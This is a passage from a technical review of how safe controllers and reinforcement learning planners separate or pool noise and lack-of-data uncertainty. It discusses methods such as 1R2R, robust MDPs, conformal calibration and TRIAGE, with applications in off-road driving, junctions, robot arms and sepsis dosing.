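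A second example did include noise. The controller had to keep five rooms within 2.5 degrees of 21 °C, using radiators whose power was known only to within 10%. The full problem had ten state components, too many for a grid, so the researchers planned for each room separately and treated the influence of neighbouring rooms as another unknown with a fixed range. This makes the plans more cautious, because each room's controller must allow for the worst influence within that range.

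### Uncertainty that grows with the command

In UPSi, whether a plan passes depends partly on the proposed action, because there is more data on some actions than on others. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (Sasfi, Padoan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this effect in linear systems. Its controller predicts directly from recorded trajectories, without first fitting a one-step model.

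The earlier dual-control example, y = θu + e, shows the idea in one dimension. If the controller knows nothing about θ except what it learned from past inputs u₁, u₂, …, then

variance of the prediction = noise variance × ( 1 + u² / Σ uᵢ² )

The 1 in the formula represents noise, which is the same for every input. The other term represents epistemic uncertainty and grows with the square of the chosen input. After 100 measurements with an input of 1, the epistemic term is 0.01 for another input of 1, but 1 for an input of 10 and 9 for an input of 30. In the earlier driving example, gentle driving reveals little about a swerve for the same reason.

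Sasfi and colleagues tested this on a simulated machine with two rotating discs joined by springs. The controller had to turn the first disc to a target angle and could apply torque to either disc. In the recorded data, the torques on the second disc had 25 times the variance of those on the first, so applying a given torque to the first disc added roughly 25 times as much epistemic variance as applying it to the second.

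Three existing methods pushed hard on the first disc, the most direct way to turn it, but the results were far from their predictions. The new controller, which plans for the worst outcome within a 90% confidence region, acted mainly through the second disc, where it had better data. Over 1,000 simulated runs, its average cost was 6.0, compared with 10.3 for the next best method, which also accounted for epistemic uncertainty but gave it less weight. The new controller's cost stayed at or below 6.5 for all five reported settings of its tuning parameter.

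The advantage is large, but all the runs used data that strongly favoured one disc, and each method planned only once, so it could not correct errors along the way. The confidence region also assumes independent recordings, but the data came from a single simulated run of 500 steps, so the 90% figure is not strictly guaranteed.

Noise is easier to plan for, because its size does not depend on the command. In a simulated building with noisy weather forecasts, the planner decided in advance how the heating would respond to later prediction errors. This let the planner run closer to the temperature limits and cut the cost over two days by 77%. It did not also account for epistemic uncertainty, because the optimization problem would then no longer be convex and a solver could get stuck on a poor plan.

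### When the model is confidently wrong

Each of these methods needs a sound estimate of the uncertainty caused by its model's lack of data. In the earlier example, every network was trained only on gentle driving and predicted a drift of about 6 centimetres on an icy valley road. UPSi would accept this plan as certain. With a noise standard deviation of 7 centimetres, a tube of two standard deviations would extend to 20 centimetres, well short of the verge at 50 centimetres. But the car would drift about 54 centimetres and hit the verge.

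This does not contradict the proof behind UPSi, which assumes the networks are accurate inside the certain set. But the filter can measure only whether the networks agree, and agreement is a much weaker sign of accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs than near the training data.

Gaussian processes have the same problem if their kernel is wrong. In the earlier example, with a length scale of 10 metres, one measurement reduces the epistemic variance 3 metres further along the road from 1 to 0.12. If grip really varies over about 2 metres, as it might with patches of ice, the variance should fall only to 0.90. A method such as ActSafe would then rule out models that it should keep, and could accept a dangerous policy as safe.

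The guarantee from Badings and colleagues likewise covers only the range that the engineer enters. A 1.5-kilogram drone might still fly safely, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The formula from Sasfi and colleagues offers some protection because it treats the effects of large commands as more uncertain, however well the data fit. But it assumes a linear system, and a tyre that starts to slide no longer responds in proportion to the steering.

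The error may also lie outside the dynamics model. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path and drives towards the obstacle. This could happen even if the predicted motion were exact and the networks' predictions agreed perfectly. UPSi would have no margin for this mistake because its tube starts from a single point, as if the state were known exactly.

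A certainty test that is rarely wrong can still let a dangerous plan through when the planner searches many plans. If the test wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans, and its mistakes are independent, a planner that tests 100 dangerous plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes.

Engineers can compare the model's predictions with new measurements and widen its uncertainty estimates if the errors are larger than expected. As and colleagues suggest recalibrating neural networks in this way, and conformal calibration sets margins directly from observed errors. Both methods need measurements from conditions like those the machine will meet, so further gentle driving would not reveal the mistake about the ice.

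Knowledge from another source can help more. Gronauer and colleagues reduced breaches to zero in their simulations by adding a rough physical model to the learned one. In the car example, an engineer could make the filter assume the road is as slippery as ice wherever the tyres have not yet been close to sliding, even if all the networks predict a good surface.

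## Can a planner treat both with a single measure of risk?

If a car leaves the road, the damage is the same whether a gust or a wrong estimate of tire grip caused it. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) bases its method, 1R2R, on this argument. The method learns a policy from a fixed dataset and applies one risk measure to the combined uncertainty, without calculating how much comes from noise and how much from missing data.

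The argument for a single measure is strongest when the dataset is fixed. A controller that will collect no more data cannot use the fact that more data would reduce some of its uncertainty. It has to avoid unfamiliar states, where its model may be wrong, and in safety-critical work it also has to avoid very noisy ones. Earlier methods used a separate technique for each. Rigter and colleagues point out that aversion to widely scattered predictions does both, because the networks in an ensemble disagree where data are scarce. A single measure also tolerates some mistakes in the estimates. If a network's estimate counts model error as noise, the split between the two is wrong, but the total may still be about right.

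### How 1R2R works

1R2R trains its policy partly on simulated transitions, which it generates as follows:

1. Start from a state in the dataset and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Draw ten possible next states from the ensemble as a whole, so that they reflect both noise and disagreement.
3. Estimate the value of each, meaning the future reward the policy can expect from there.
4. Shift probability towards the states with low values.
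5. Draw the next state using the new probabilities, record the transition, and repeat for up to five steps.

If the risk measure is CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, the fourth step gives each of the five lowest-valued states a probability of 20% and discards the others. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy on equal numbers of real and simulated transitions. Actions with scattered outcomes look bad in this data, so the policy learns to avoid them.

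For bell curves, Rigter and colleagues prove that the penalty depends only on the total:

CVaR of the value = mean value − c |K| √(epistemic variance + aleatoric variance)

K converts a change in the state into a change in value, and c depends on the chosen fraction of outcomes and is about 1.75 for the worst tenth. The ridge and the valley road both have a total standard deviation of 25 centimetres, so this formula gives both a penalty equivalent to 44 centimetres of extra drift.

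The risk measure is dynamic, so it applies at every step instead of once to the whole run. Taking the worst half of outcomes at each of five steps leaves only runs that would normally occur once in 32 attempts. Mild settings can therefore make a policy very cautious, and Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that the right setting is difficult to choose.

### Benchmark results

The first tests used three simulated robots with no random disturbances. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. With data from partly trained policies, 1R2R scored 74.5 on HalfCheetah, 80.2 on Hopper and 63.9 on Walker2D. CODAC, which handles missing data and noise separately, scored 62.8, 63.9 and 84.0. RAMBO, an earlier method from the same researchers, ignores the risk from noise and scored higher than 1R2R on all three robots, with 77.6, 92.8 and 86.9. When the researchers removed the risk-averse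 sampling from 1R2R, training became unstable or performance fell on many datasets, so risk aversion alone can keep a policy close to its data.

Two other tasks had real randomness. In one, the agent had to exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuated. In the other, it chose doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varied. The table gives the average score over the worst tenth of runs, which was the objective, and the average over all runs.

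| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, all runs | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| 1R2R without risk-averse sampling | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

On the currency task, risk aversion doubled the score in the worst tenth of runs and lowered the average by about a fifth. Nearly all of that gain came from avoiding noise, since a single network, which cannot detect a lack of data through disagreement between models, did almost as well as the ensemble. On the HIV task, RAMBO nearly matched 1R2R without any aversion to noise.

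The last tests used 12 datasets and pushed Hopper and Walker2D with random forces resembling wind. Rigter and colleagues conclude that 1R2R considerably outperforms earlier risk-sensitive methods. Averaged over all 12 datasets, however, its score in the worst tenth of runs was 36.9, compared with 34.4 for CODAC and 42.4 for CQL, which ignores risk from noise. 1R2R was ahead of both on the eight datasets from partly trained policies but well behind CQL on the four that included expert data.

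These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pooling, because CODAC differs in other ways, such as having no dynamics model. The researchers also chose 1R2R's settings for each dataset by testing the resulting policies in the task itself, which an operator could not do on a machine too dangerous to experiment on.

### Two systems under a 6% limit

Suppose one system is known to fail on 5% of trips. A second system fails on either 0% or 10% of trips, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. The average failure probability is 5% for both, so a test that limits the average to 6% passes both. A test that applies the same limit to the worst plausible model passes the first system and rejects the second.

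The pooled figure doesn't show the 50% chance that the second system's real failure rate is well over the limit. It also doesn't show the value of testing, since twenty trips without a failure would lower the second system's estimated failure rate to about 1% but leave the first system's at 5%.

The worst-model test can still reject the better system. If a machine must complete ten trips without failing, the first system has a 60% chance of success. The second has a 67% chance, because there is an even chance that it never fails. Someone who trusts the even odds and cares only about completing the ten trips should choose the second system, even though the test rejects it.

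Many people would still prefer the first system. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961 with bets on coloured balls. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer the first urn whether they bet on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify both choices, because if it is below one half, the probability of drawing black must be above one half. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities that is separate from a dislike of risk.

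Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake depends partly on where the odds come from. The pooled test passes the second system if the probability of the bad case is no more than 60%. That leaves some room for error if engineers have good evidence for even odds, but if they are guessing the odds, the test result is also a guess. The worst-model test doesn't use odds, but it requires a list of plausible models, and adding one far-fetched model can change the result.

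### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a planning problem by giving the reward and the probability of each next state for every state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with a collection of possible ones, 𝒫, and looks for the policy π with the best worst case:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E( total reward | π, P )

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the idea to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", because the formula averages over noise but takes the worst case over models. Applying the formula to failure rates gives the worst-model test above.

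Finding the worst case is NP-hard for general collections of models, so no efficient method is known. Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, which in its simplest form means that the worst-case probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that this can be very conservative when the probabilities depend on shared factors. For example, a tall van might slide off one bend if the road is icy and tip over on the next if the road has good grip. A rectangular worst case combines both dangers, even though the road surface is the same at both bends. The paper instead links all the probabilities to a few shared factors, which in this example would keep the grip the same at both bends. It also describes an alternative by Delage and Mannor, who optimize a percentile of performance across the possible models instead of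 the worst case.

1R2R plans against a different kind of worst case. CVaR over the worst fraction α of outcomes equals the worst expected outcome when an adversary may multiply any outcome's probability by up to 1/α. With α = 0.5, the adversary can double each system's average failure probability from 5% to 10%. A pooled measure strict enough to reject the second system under the 6% limit therefore also rejects the first.

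### Composite risk measures

A composite risk measure lets a planner set its caution about noise separately from its caution about lack of data. It applies one risk measure to the noise within each plausible model, then another to the results across the models. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) proves that if both measures are coherent, so is the combination. A coherent measure follows a set of consistency rules, one of which is that the risk of two combined losses can't exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is coherent, unlike variance.

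The next table applies the average and the worst-half CVaR to the same two systems, counting each failure as a cost of 1:

| Measure within each model | Measure across models | Fails 5% of the time | Fails 0% or 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | Worst half | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Worst half | Average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst half | Worst half | 0.10 | 0.20 |

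Only the rows that take the worst half across models distinguish the two systems. Averaging CVaR across models can also understate the total risk. Over the worst twentieth of outcomes, the second system's pooled CVaR is 1, because those outcomes are all failures. The average of its two models' CVaRs is 0.5, because one of the models never fails.

Eriksson and colleagues tested composite CVaR on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. Their agent learned by trial and error, using four networks that predicted the distribution of total reward. It crashed 341 times on average over 20 training runs. A version that averaged over the networks crashed 646 times, and one with no aversion to either kind of uncertainty crashed 617 times.

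The result supports caution about disagreement between models, but it doesn't show that a planner must treat disagreement separately from noise. Composite CVaR takes a worst fraction twice, so it is more cautious overall, and the experiment did not include a pooled CVaR tuned to be equally cautious. Rigter and colleagues name composite measures as a next step for 1R2R, particularly where the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are poorly calibrated.

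### One region with a coverage guarantee

A planner can also treat both kinds of uncertainty together by measuring its prediction errors. Conformal prediction uses these errors to construct a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) applies it to dynamics models in a method called LUCCa.

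Suppose a model predicts a car's next position with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and an engineer has recorded 99 new transitions. The engineer divides each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and sorts the results by size. If the next transition comes from the same conditions, its scaled error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. If the model's bell curve were correct, that 90th error would be about 1.64 standard deviations. If it is 3.28 instead, LUCCa doubles the standard deviation to 0.4 metres, which widens the predicted region to cover noise and model error together.

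LUCCa also uses a decision tree to divide the states and actions into areas with similar errors and calculates a separate factor for each area. This lets the planner keep narrow margins where the model is accurate.

Marques and Berenson simulated a robot that had to pass obstacles on a floor with slippery areas that its model ignored. The robot collided in 1 of 120 runs with LUCCa, and in 70 with the same model but no calibration. The uncalibrated planner allowed only for noise, so the experiment shows the danger of ignoring model error, but not that pooling noise and model error is better than treating them separately.

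The coverage guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The calibration data must be exchangeable with the data in use, meaning that any order of the transitions is equally likely. Recordings from a dry road give no guarantee on ice. A planner that seeks out unusual actions can also break this condition.
- The guarantee is an average over the situations in each area, so coverage can be lower in some of them.
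- It covers one step. The proof for longer plans assumes a linear model, a planner that corrects earlier errors at every step, and at least as many control inputs as state variables. The test robot had two inputs and four state variables, although its regions still covered at least 90% of outcomes at every step in the coverage tests.
- Even 90% coverage at each step does not mean 90% for the whole plan. Over the eight steps that the planner looked ahead, the chance of leaving at least one region could in principle be as high as 80%.

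Treating a correctable error as extra spread can also waste space. On the valley road, the model predicts a mean drift of 30 centimetres. If the grip is poor, calibration runs would show drifts of around 54 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 7. LUCCa would keep the prediction at 30 and widen the 90% region to about 33 centimetres on either side. Refitting the model to the same runs would move the prediction to 54, and the region would need only about 12 centimetres on either side.

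### CAPSULE

A recent controller shows that a method can claim to cover total uncertainty and still leave part of it out. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, train an ensemble on recorded data, then use it to correct the actions of a reinforcement learning agent. The correction relies on a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Each action must satisfy

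h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(present state)

where α is between 0 and 1, so the system can approach the safety limit only gradually. The controller makes the smallest correction that meets this condition, and can relax it at a high penalty if no action does.

To allow for uncertainty, CAPSULE shifts the predicted next state by a multiple of a standard deviation before checking the condition. Narava and colleagues write that their model captures total uncertainty, but the standard deviation in their formula is the average of the noise levels that the networks predict. It leaves out disagreement between the networks, which on the valley road would reduce a margin of two standard deviations from 50 centimetres to 14.

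The formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. As written, this is cautious only when lower values are more dangerous. For an upper speed limit, the planner should add the margin instead.

Three simulated robots had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. CAPSULE broke the limit less often than three standard methods and earned comparable rewards. The ensemble had trained on a million transitions, so its members may have disagreed little. The results therefore provide little evidence about pooling the two kinds of uncertainty.

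### Comparing pooled and separate penalties

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared penalties for policies learned from fixed data. Each penalty was scored on how well it ranked predictions by their true error, with 1 being a perfect ranking. On data from unfamiliar policies, the ensemble's total standard deviation, which pools disagreement and noise, scored 0.82 for HalfCheetah and 0.79 for Hopper. The largest gap between any two networks' means scored 0.79 and 0.77, and the largest predicted noise scored 0.78 and 0.71. When an automatic search chose the settings for 12 datasets, it picked a pooled penalty for nine, the noise penalty for three, and the penalty based only on disagreement between means for none.

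This is good evidence for pooling, but the simulators had no randomness. Any noise the networks predicted there reflected model error, so adding it to the disagreement combined two signals of the same problem. Pooling might work less well where much of the predicted noise is real. Researchers in this field also use the terms loosely, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that they have interpreted the same kind of penalty as aleatoric, epistemic or both.

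In another test without randomness, penalising disagreement generally worked better than penalising noise. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) compared the two penalties under four conditions on a simulated walking robot. The disagreement penalty did significantly better in three conditions, and the result in the fourth was inconclusive. The experiment did not test a pooled penalty.

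Depeweg and colleagues still provide the closest comparison with both fixed data and real noise. The best weights differed between the industrial benchmark and the wind turbine, so separate weights helped even without further learning. However, an engineer who cannot tune them in a simulator has a reason to prefer a single weight.

A single weight can still be hard to set. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot with a penalty on disagreement. When the penalty was too small, the policy exploited errors in the model, and when it was too large, the robot often stood still. A pooled penalty large enough to prevent the policy from exploiting model errors may also discourage useful movements that are merely noisy.

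Pooling the two sources of uncertainty does the least harm when the data are fixed, the controller will learn nothing more, and the planner measures the spread of the final outcome instead of adding up the spread at each step. The last condition matters because a persistent error that is small relative to the noise at each step can accumulate over many steps. If each step has noise with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres and an unknown constant bias with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the bias increases the standard deviation of the total error by 4% over one step and 60% over 20 steps. 1R2R samples from the whole ensemble again at each step, so its simulated runs do not keep the bias constant, though always favouring bad outcomes may partly compensate.

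A single risk measure can work even for a controller that keeps learning, if the model it plans with represents that learning. In his thesis, Rigter applies CVaR to the total reward in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, where the state includes the planner's current beliefs about the model. Each simulated run updates those beliefs as new observations arrive. The objective combines both kinds of uncertainty, but the simulation must treat them differently, because observations narrow the range of plausible models but do not reduce the noise.

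## In which safety-critical settings has the distinction been used?

Researchers have built the distinction into controllers for off-road vehicles, road junctions, robot arms and drug dosing. Most of this work has stayed in simulation, with off-road driving as the main exception. Nuclear engineers have separated the two kinds of uncertainty for decades, though they use them to assess risk and not to steer a machine. The definition of noise changes from one setting to the next:

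| Setting | Treated as noise | Treated as lack of data or knowledge | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road driving | Errors the dynamics model cannot predict, or different grip on plants that look alike | Unmapped ground, or terrain unlike the training data | Full-sized vehicle, model car, walking robot |
| Road junctions | Hidden cars and other drivers' intentions | Traffic unlike the training traffic | Simulation |
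| Robot arm | Corrupted sensor readings | Changed mass or friction | Simulation |
| Sepsis treatment | Variation in how patients respond | Rare combinations of patient and dose | Past hospital records |
| Earthquake risk at nuclear plants | Variation from one earthquake to the next | Disagreement between scientific models | Not a controller |

### Off-road driving

Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, drove a full-sized off-road buggy across fields, woods and trails without a prior map. Its MPC planner simulates about 18,000 candidate command sequences five seconds ahead. For each one it predicts a bell curve, whose covariance P grows from step to step:

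next P = A P Aᵀ + Q Δt

The matrix A carries existing errors forward, so a small error in heading becomes a growing error in position. Q is the noise added over a time step Δt, and a neural network predicts Q from the vehicle's state and commands.

Gibson and colleagues write that their model "only really provides an estimation of aleatoric uncertainty". They suggest that it could be one member of an ensemble.

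Some of the noise the dynamics model learns would shrink with better information. Surface type is not one of its inputs, and Gibson and colleagues think it probably learns an average uncertainty over all the terrain in its data. When the buggy entered a muddy field, it slid sideways at up to 5 metres per second, which the model had not predicted. A model that could detect mud might have predicted part of the slide.

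The planner turns the bell curve into nine possible states. One is the mean, and the others lie a chosen number of standard deviations to either side in position, heading and speed. At each instant the planner uses the highest cost among the nine, so a wide spread raises the cost a lot next to a tree and very little in an open field. RAZER, by contrast, penalizes noise wherever it occurs. Gibson and colleagues found that kind of direct penalty hard to tune, because driving fast always involves a lot of uncertainty.

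On the same trails, reducing the spread from two standard deviations to one cut the time for the first 1.9 kilometres from 204 to 179 seconds, and for a later kilometre from 99 to 93 seconds. The wider margin therefore slowed the runs, but one run at each setting is too few to measure how many accidents it prevents. An earlier version of the system, which used hand-written speed rules, had rolled into a ditch at a narrow gap between the ditch and a tree. The new planner slowed down and got through.

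The planner handles missing ground data separately. If the sensors return too few points from a patch of ground, it treats that patch as a lethal obstacle, because a ditch or cliff edge often appears only as a gap in the data. The whole five-second plan, including all nine states at each instant, has to stay on known ground. The buggy needs less than five seconds to stop from full speed, so it can always halt before reaching unknown ground.

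This rule was the main limit on speed along trails. It accounts for ignorance about the map, but it does not detect when the dynamics network is in unfamiliar conditions, as it was in the mud.

In *EVORA*, Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023) estimated both kinds of uncertainty about traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it commands. Two bushes may look identical to the robot's sensors even though one bends out of the way and the other stops the wheels. Cai and colleagues call this variation aleatoric. Their network predicts a full distribution of traction for each patch of ground, rather than just the average, because the distribution often has two peaks and the average lies between them.

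The planner replaces the average traction with its CVaR, the mean over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Suppose a type of bush gives a traction of 0.9 in 70% of cases and 0.2 in the other 30%. The average is 0.69. Over the worst half of cases, the mean is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.48. If the command is 1.5 metres per second, the planner simulates the robot at 0.72 metres per second instead of 1.04. The robot may still cross the bushes if the detour is long enough.

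A second network detects unfamiliar terrain by estimating how common a patch's features were in the training data. If the patch scores below a threshold, the planner adds a large penalty for crossing it, because the predicted traction there may be unreliable.

Cai and colleagues tested the response to noise on a model car driving laps of an indoor track with artificial vegetation. The car could take a shortcut through the plants or go around them. Over five races, planning with the average over the worst 80% of traction values gave the best times and no failures. A planner that used plain average traction always turned too late for the shortcut. Results were similar on Spot, a four-legged robot, in tall grass and bushes over six trips per method.

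In a simulated test with vegetation covering 70% of the central area, the planner with the highest success rate heavily penalized all vegetation, in effect treating noisy terrain as forbidden, and always went around it. Planners that used CVaR were faster but failed more often. CVaR also stopped helping at very cautious settings, because the simulated robot moved so slowly that no plan seemed to make progress, and it became stuck.

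To test planning on unfamiliar terrain, Cai and colleagues trained on traction data from one forest and used a second forest for a simulated test. Raising the threshold improved the success rate by up to 30% but made routes longer. They then sent the robot Spot through vegetation much taller than any in its training data. Spot got stuck without the penalty and people had to steer it out, but with the penalty it needed no help over six trips and arrived sooner.

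This is the best hardware evidence from any of these settings that a robot benefits from responding to both kinds of uncertainty. It does not show that the robot must respond to each kind differently, because no test included a planner that applied a single penalty to the total uncertainty. Cai and colleagues also warn that the planner relies on the assumption that low traction makes a trip slower, which may not hold for other systems. The method may fail if a change of season or light causes the software to mislabel the terrain.

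### Road junctions

Researchers on automated driving have concentrated on junctions without traffic lights, where buildings hide approaching cars. In a simulation by Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), a 12-metre lorry must cross such a junction and give way to other traffic. *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, the paper reporting this work, counts as noise both whether a hidden car will appear and whether a visible one will turn or go straight on. More training cannot reveal what is behind a building on a particular trip, although driving slowly up to the corner can.

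The agent learns the distribution of future reward for each action without using a dynamics model. It receives 10 points for crossing and −10 for a collision. Ten networks each predict the quantiles of this distribution. To estimate noise, the agent averages the networks' predictions for each quantile and takes the variance across quantiles. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, it takes the variance of the networks' mean predictions.

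If the figure for either kind of uncertainty exceeds its own threshold, the lorry stops before the junction. If it can no longer stop in time, it carries out the action the agent had chosen.

The noise thresholds are easier to interpret as collision risks. If every crossing scored 10 points without a collision and −10 with one, and the probability of collision were p, the variance would be 400 p(1 − p). A standard deviation of 1.5 would mean a collision risk of about 0.6%, and a standard deviation of 1.0 a risk of about 0.25%. In practice, differences in crossing time also affect the variance.

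Hoel and colleagues tested five trained agents on 1,000 crossings each in dense traffic of the kind used for training:

| When the lorry stops | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 seconds |
| Noise above 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 seconds |
| Noise above 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 seconds |
| Noise above 1.5 or disagreement above 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 seconds |

A stricter noise threshold removed the last collisions but added 24 seconds to the average crossing, while adding a threshold on disagreement between the networks removed them and added less than 2 seconds. This is probably because some dangerous situations were rare in training, so the networks' outputs still differed in them. Estimating noise and disagreement separately was useful here even though both triggered the same action. However, these last collisions numbered only about three per thousand crossings,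 and Hoel and colleagues did not test a threshold on total variance.

The test for lack of data raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 metres per second, the limit in training, to 25. The lorry started close to the junction with a clear view, so that no cars were hidden. Without a threshold on disagreement, collisions increased with the speed of the traffic. A strict threshold kept collisions low, but more runs ended with the lorry still waiting when time ran out.

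Engineers can then add fast cars to the training set. Hoel and colleagues suggest that guiding further training may be a more important use of the epistemic estimate than triggering a stop. They also think a real vehicle would probably need a separate safety layer underneath the learned agent.

In more recent work, both kinds of uncertainty still tend to trigger the same response. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026), an expert controller briefly takes over a simulated car during training when the estimate of either kind of uncertainty is high compared with its own recent values. The learning agent then learns from the recorded manoeuvre.

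The epistemic estimate averages disagreement over all possible actions, because it is meant to show how well the agent knows the situation. The noise estimate covers only the worse part of the distribution of outcomes for the action the agent intends to take.

Abouelazm and colleagues report that the advice improved the success rate by 5% to 7% over the same type of agent without it. Their thresholds adapt as the agent learns and its uncertainty falls, but exceeding one means only that uncertainty is unusual compared with recent values. If each threshold is the 90th percentile of those values, each estimate will still exceed its threshold about 10% of the time once learning has levelled off, however safe the agent has become. If the two estimates are independent, at least one will exceed its threshold about 19% of the time. A fixed budget for advice and a waiting period between requests limit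 unnecessary requests.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, estimate uncertainty from lack of data (epistemic) and from inherent noise (aleatoric) separately, then add the two. Their agent predicts distributions of future reward with an ensemble of networks. The epistemic part is the variance of the networks' CVaR values, and the aleatoric part is the average variance within each network's worst outcomes. Their sum adjusts how strictly a safety filter corrects the agent's actions, so the filter would react identically if the two values were swapped. Li and colleagues report a better balance between safety and speed than other methods of safe reinforcement learning, both in ordinary simulated traffic and in unfamiliar situations. The result supports adjusting a filter to total uncertainty.

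### Robot manipulation

A robot arm that works near people or fragile objects needs to know how reliably its movements will succeed. Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, trained a network to predict how far an object moves when a robot pushes it, and how much that movement varies. Their planner uses a lower bound on the probability that the object ends within a distance r of the goal:

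probability of success ≥ 1 − ( d² + total variance ) / r²

Here d is the distance from the predicted mean position to the goal, and the total variance is the sum of the variances in each direction. If r is 5 centimetres, d is 1 centimetre and the total variance is 4 square centimetres, the probability is at least 80%. If the total variance is 9 square centimetres, the bound falls to 60%. The planner may therefore choose a longer push from a side where the object moves more predictably. This improved the success rate in simulation and on a real robot.

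The network estimates only the inherent noise, though Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that epistemic uncertainty also matters when data are scarce. The bound holds for a distribution of any shape, but only if the predicted mean and variance are correct.

*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) went furthest in matching the response to the cause of the uncertainty. In its simulation, a robot arm has to lift a cube. The method treats corrupted sensor readings as aleatoric uncertainty and responds by improving the readings. It treats a change in the cube's weight or friction as epistemic uncertainty and responds with gentler movements.

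The sensor alarm measures how far the current readings are from their normal average, allowing for their usual spread and correlation. It goes off when this distance exceeds the 95th percentile of its normal values. The controller then takes five readings and averages them, which cuts the variance of independent noise to a fifth.

The dynamics alarm uses five networks that predict how the readings will change after each command. It compares their average prediction with the change that follows, so it measures prediction error rather than disagreement among the networks. Kumar and colleagues trained the networks on noisy readings paired with the true changes to stop sensor noise from setting off the alarm. When this alarm goes off, the controller reduces every command by 30%.

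The comparison controller had the same two alarms but applied both responses whenever either alarm went off. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 attempts in which the arm lifted the cube:

| Controller | Normal conditions | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no response | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always average the readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
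| Always reduce the commands | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Both responses to either alarm | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Matching response to each alarm | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

The matched controller had the highest success rate in all three disturbed conditions. With the heavier cube, applying both responses to either alarm was slightly worse than doing nothing. A gap of 2.3 percentage points could be chance, but Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in all four variations of weight and friction they tried.

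The result also held for different strengths of response. When the reduction in commands rose from 15% to 50%, the comparison controller's success rate with both problems present fell from 63.2% to 54.8%, while the matched controller's stayed between 79.1% and 80.4%.

This directly tests whether different causes need different responses, which most of the driving studies do not do. Both controllers used the same two alarms, so the test does not compare separate estimates with a single estimate of total uncertainty.

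The size of the advantage may not carry over to a real arm. The controller gets its five new readings by adding sensor noise to the simulator's true state. A real robot has no access to that state, and repeated readings would not correct a sensor that has drifted. The procedure may also add noise to readings that were already accurate. That would explain why averaging the readings reduced success with the heavier cube, and it would artificially disadvantage the comparison controller in that test. A well-designed filter on a real robot might do less harm.

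The alarms can also indicate the wrong cause. An arm in an unusual position would set off the sensor alarm even if every reading were exact. EVORA uses a similar measure of unfamiliarity to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.048 between their two signals, but they measured it on 21,324 detections of people in video, not on the robot arm. A low correlation also would not prove that each signal tracks its own cause.

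The alarms needed calibration on the moving robot. With a threshold set from stored data, the dynamics alarm went off at more than 98% of steps under normal conditions. A calibration run of 300 steps brought this below 1%.

### Drug dosing

In medicine, the controller may be a program that recommends a dose and leaves the decision to a doctor. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) studied treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program learns from past intensive-care records what doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure to give in each four-hour period. It groups patients into 752 states and chooses among 25 combinations of doses.

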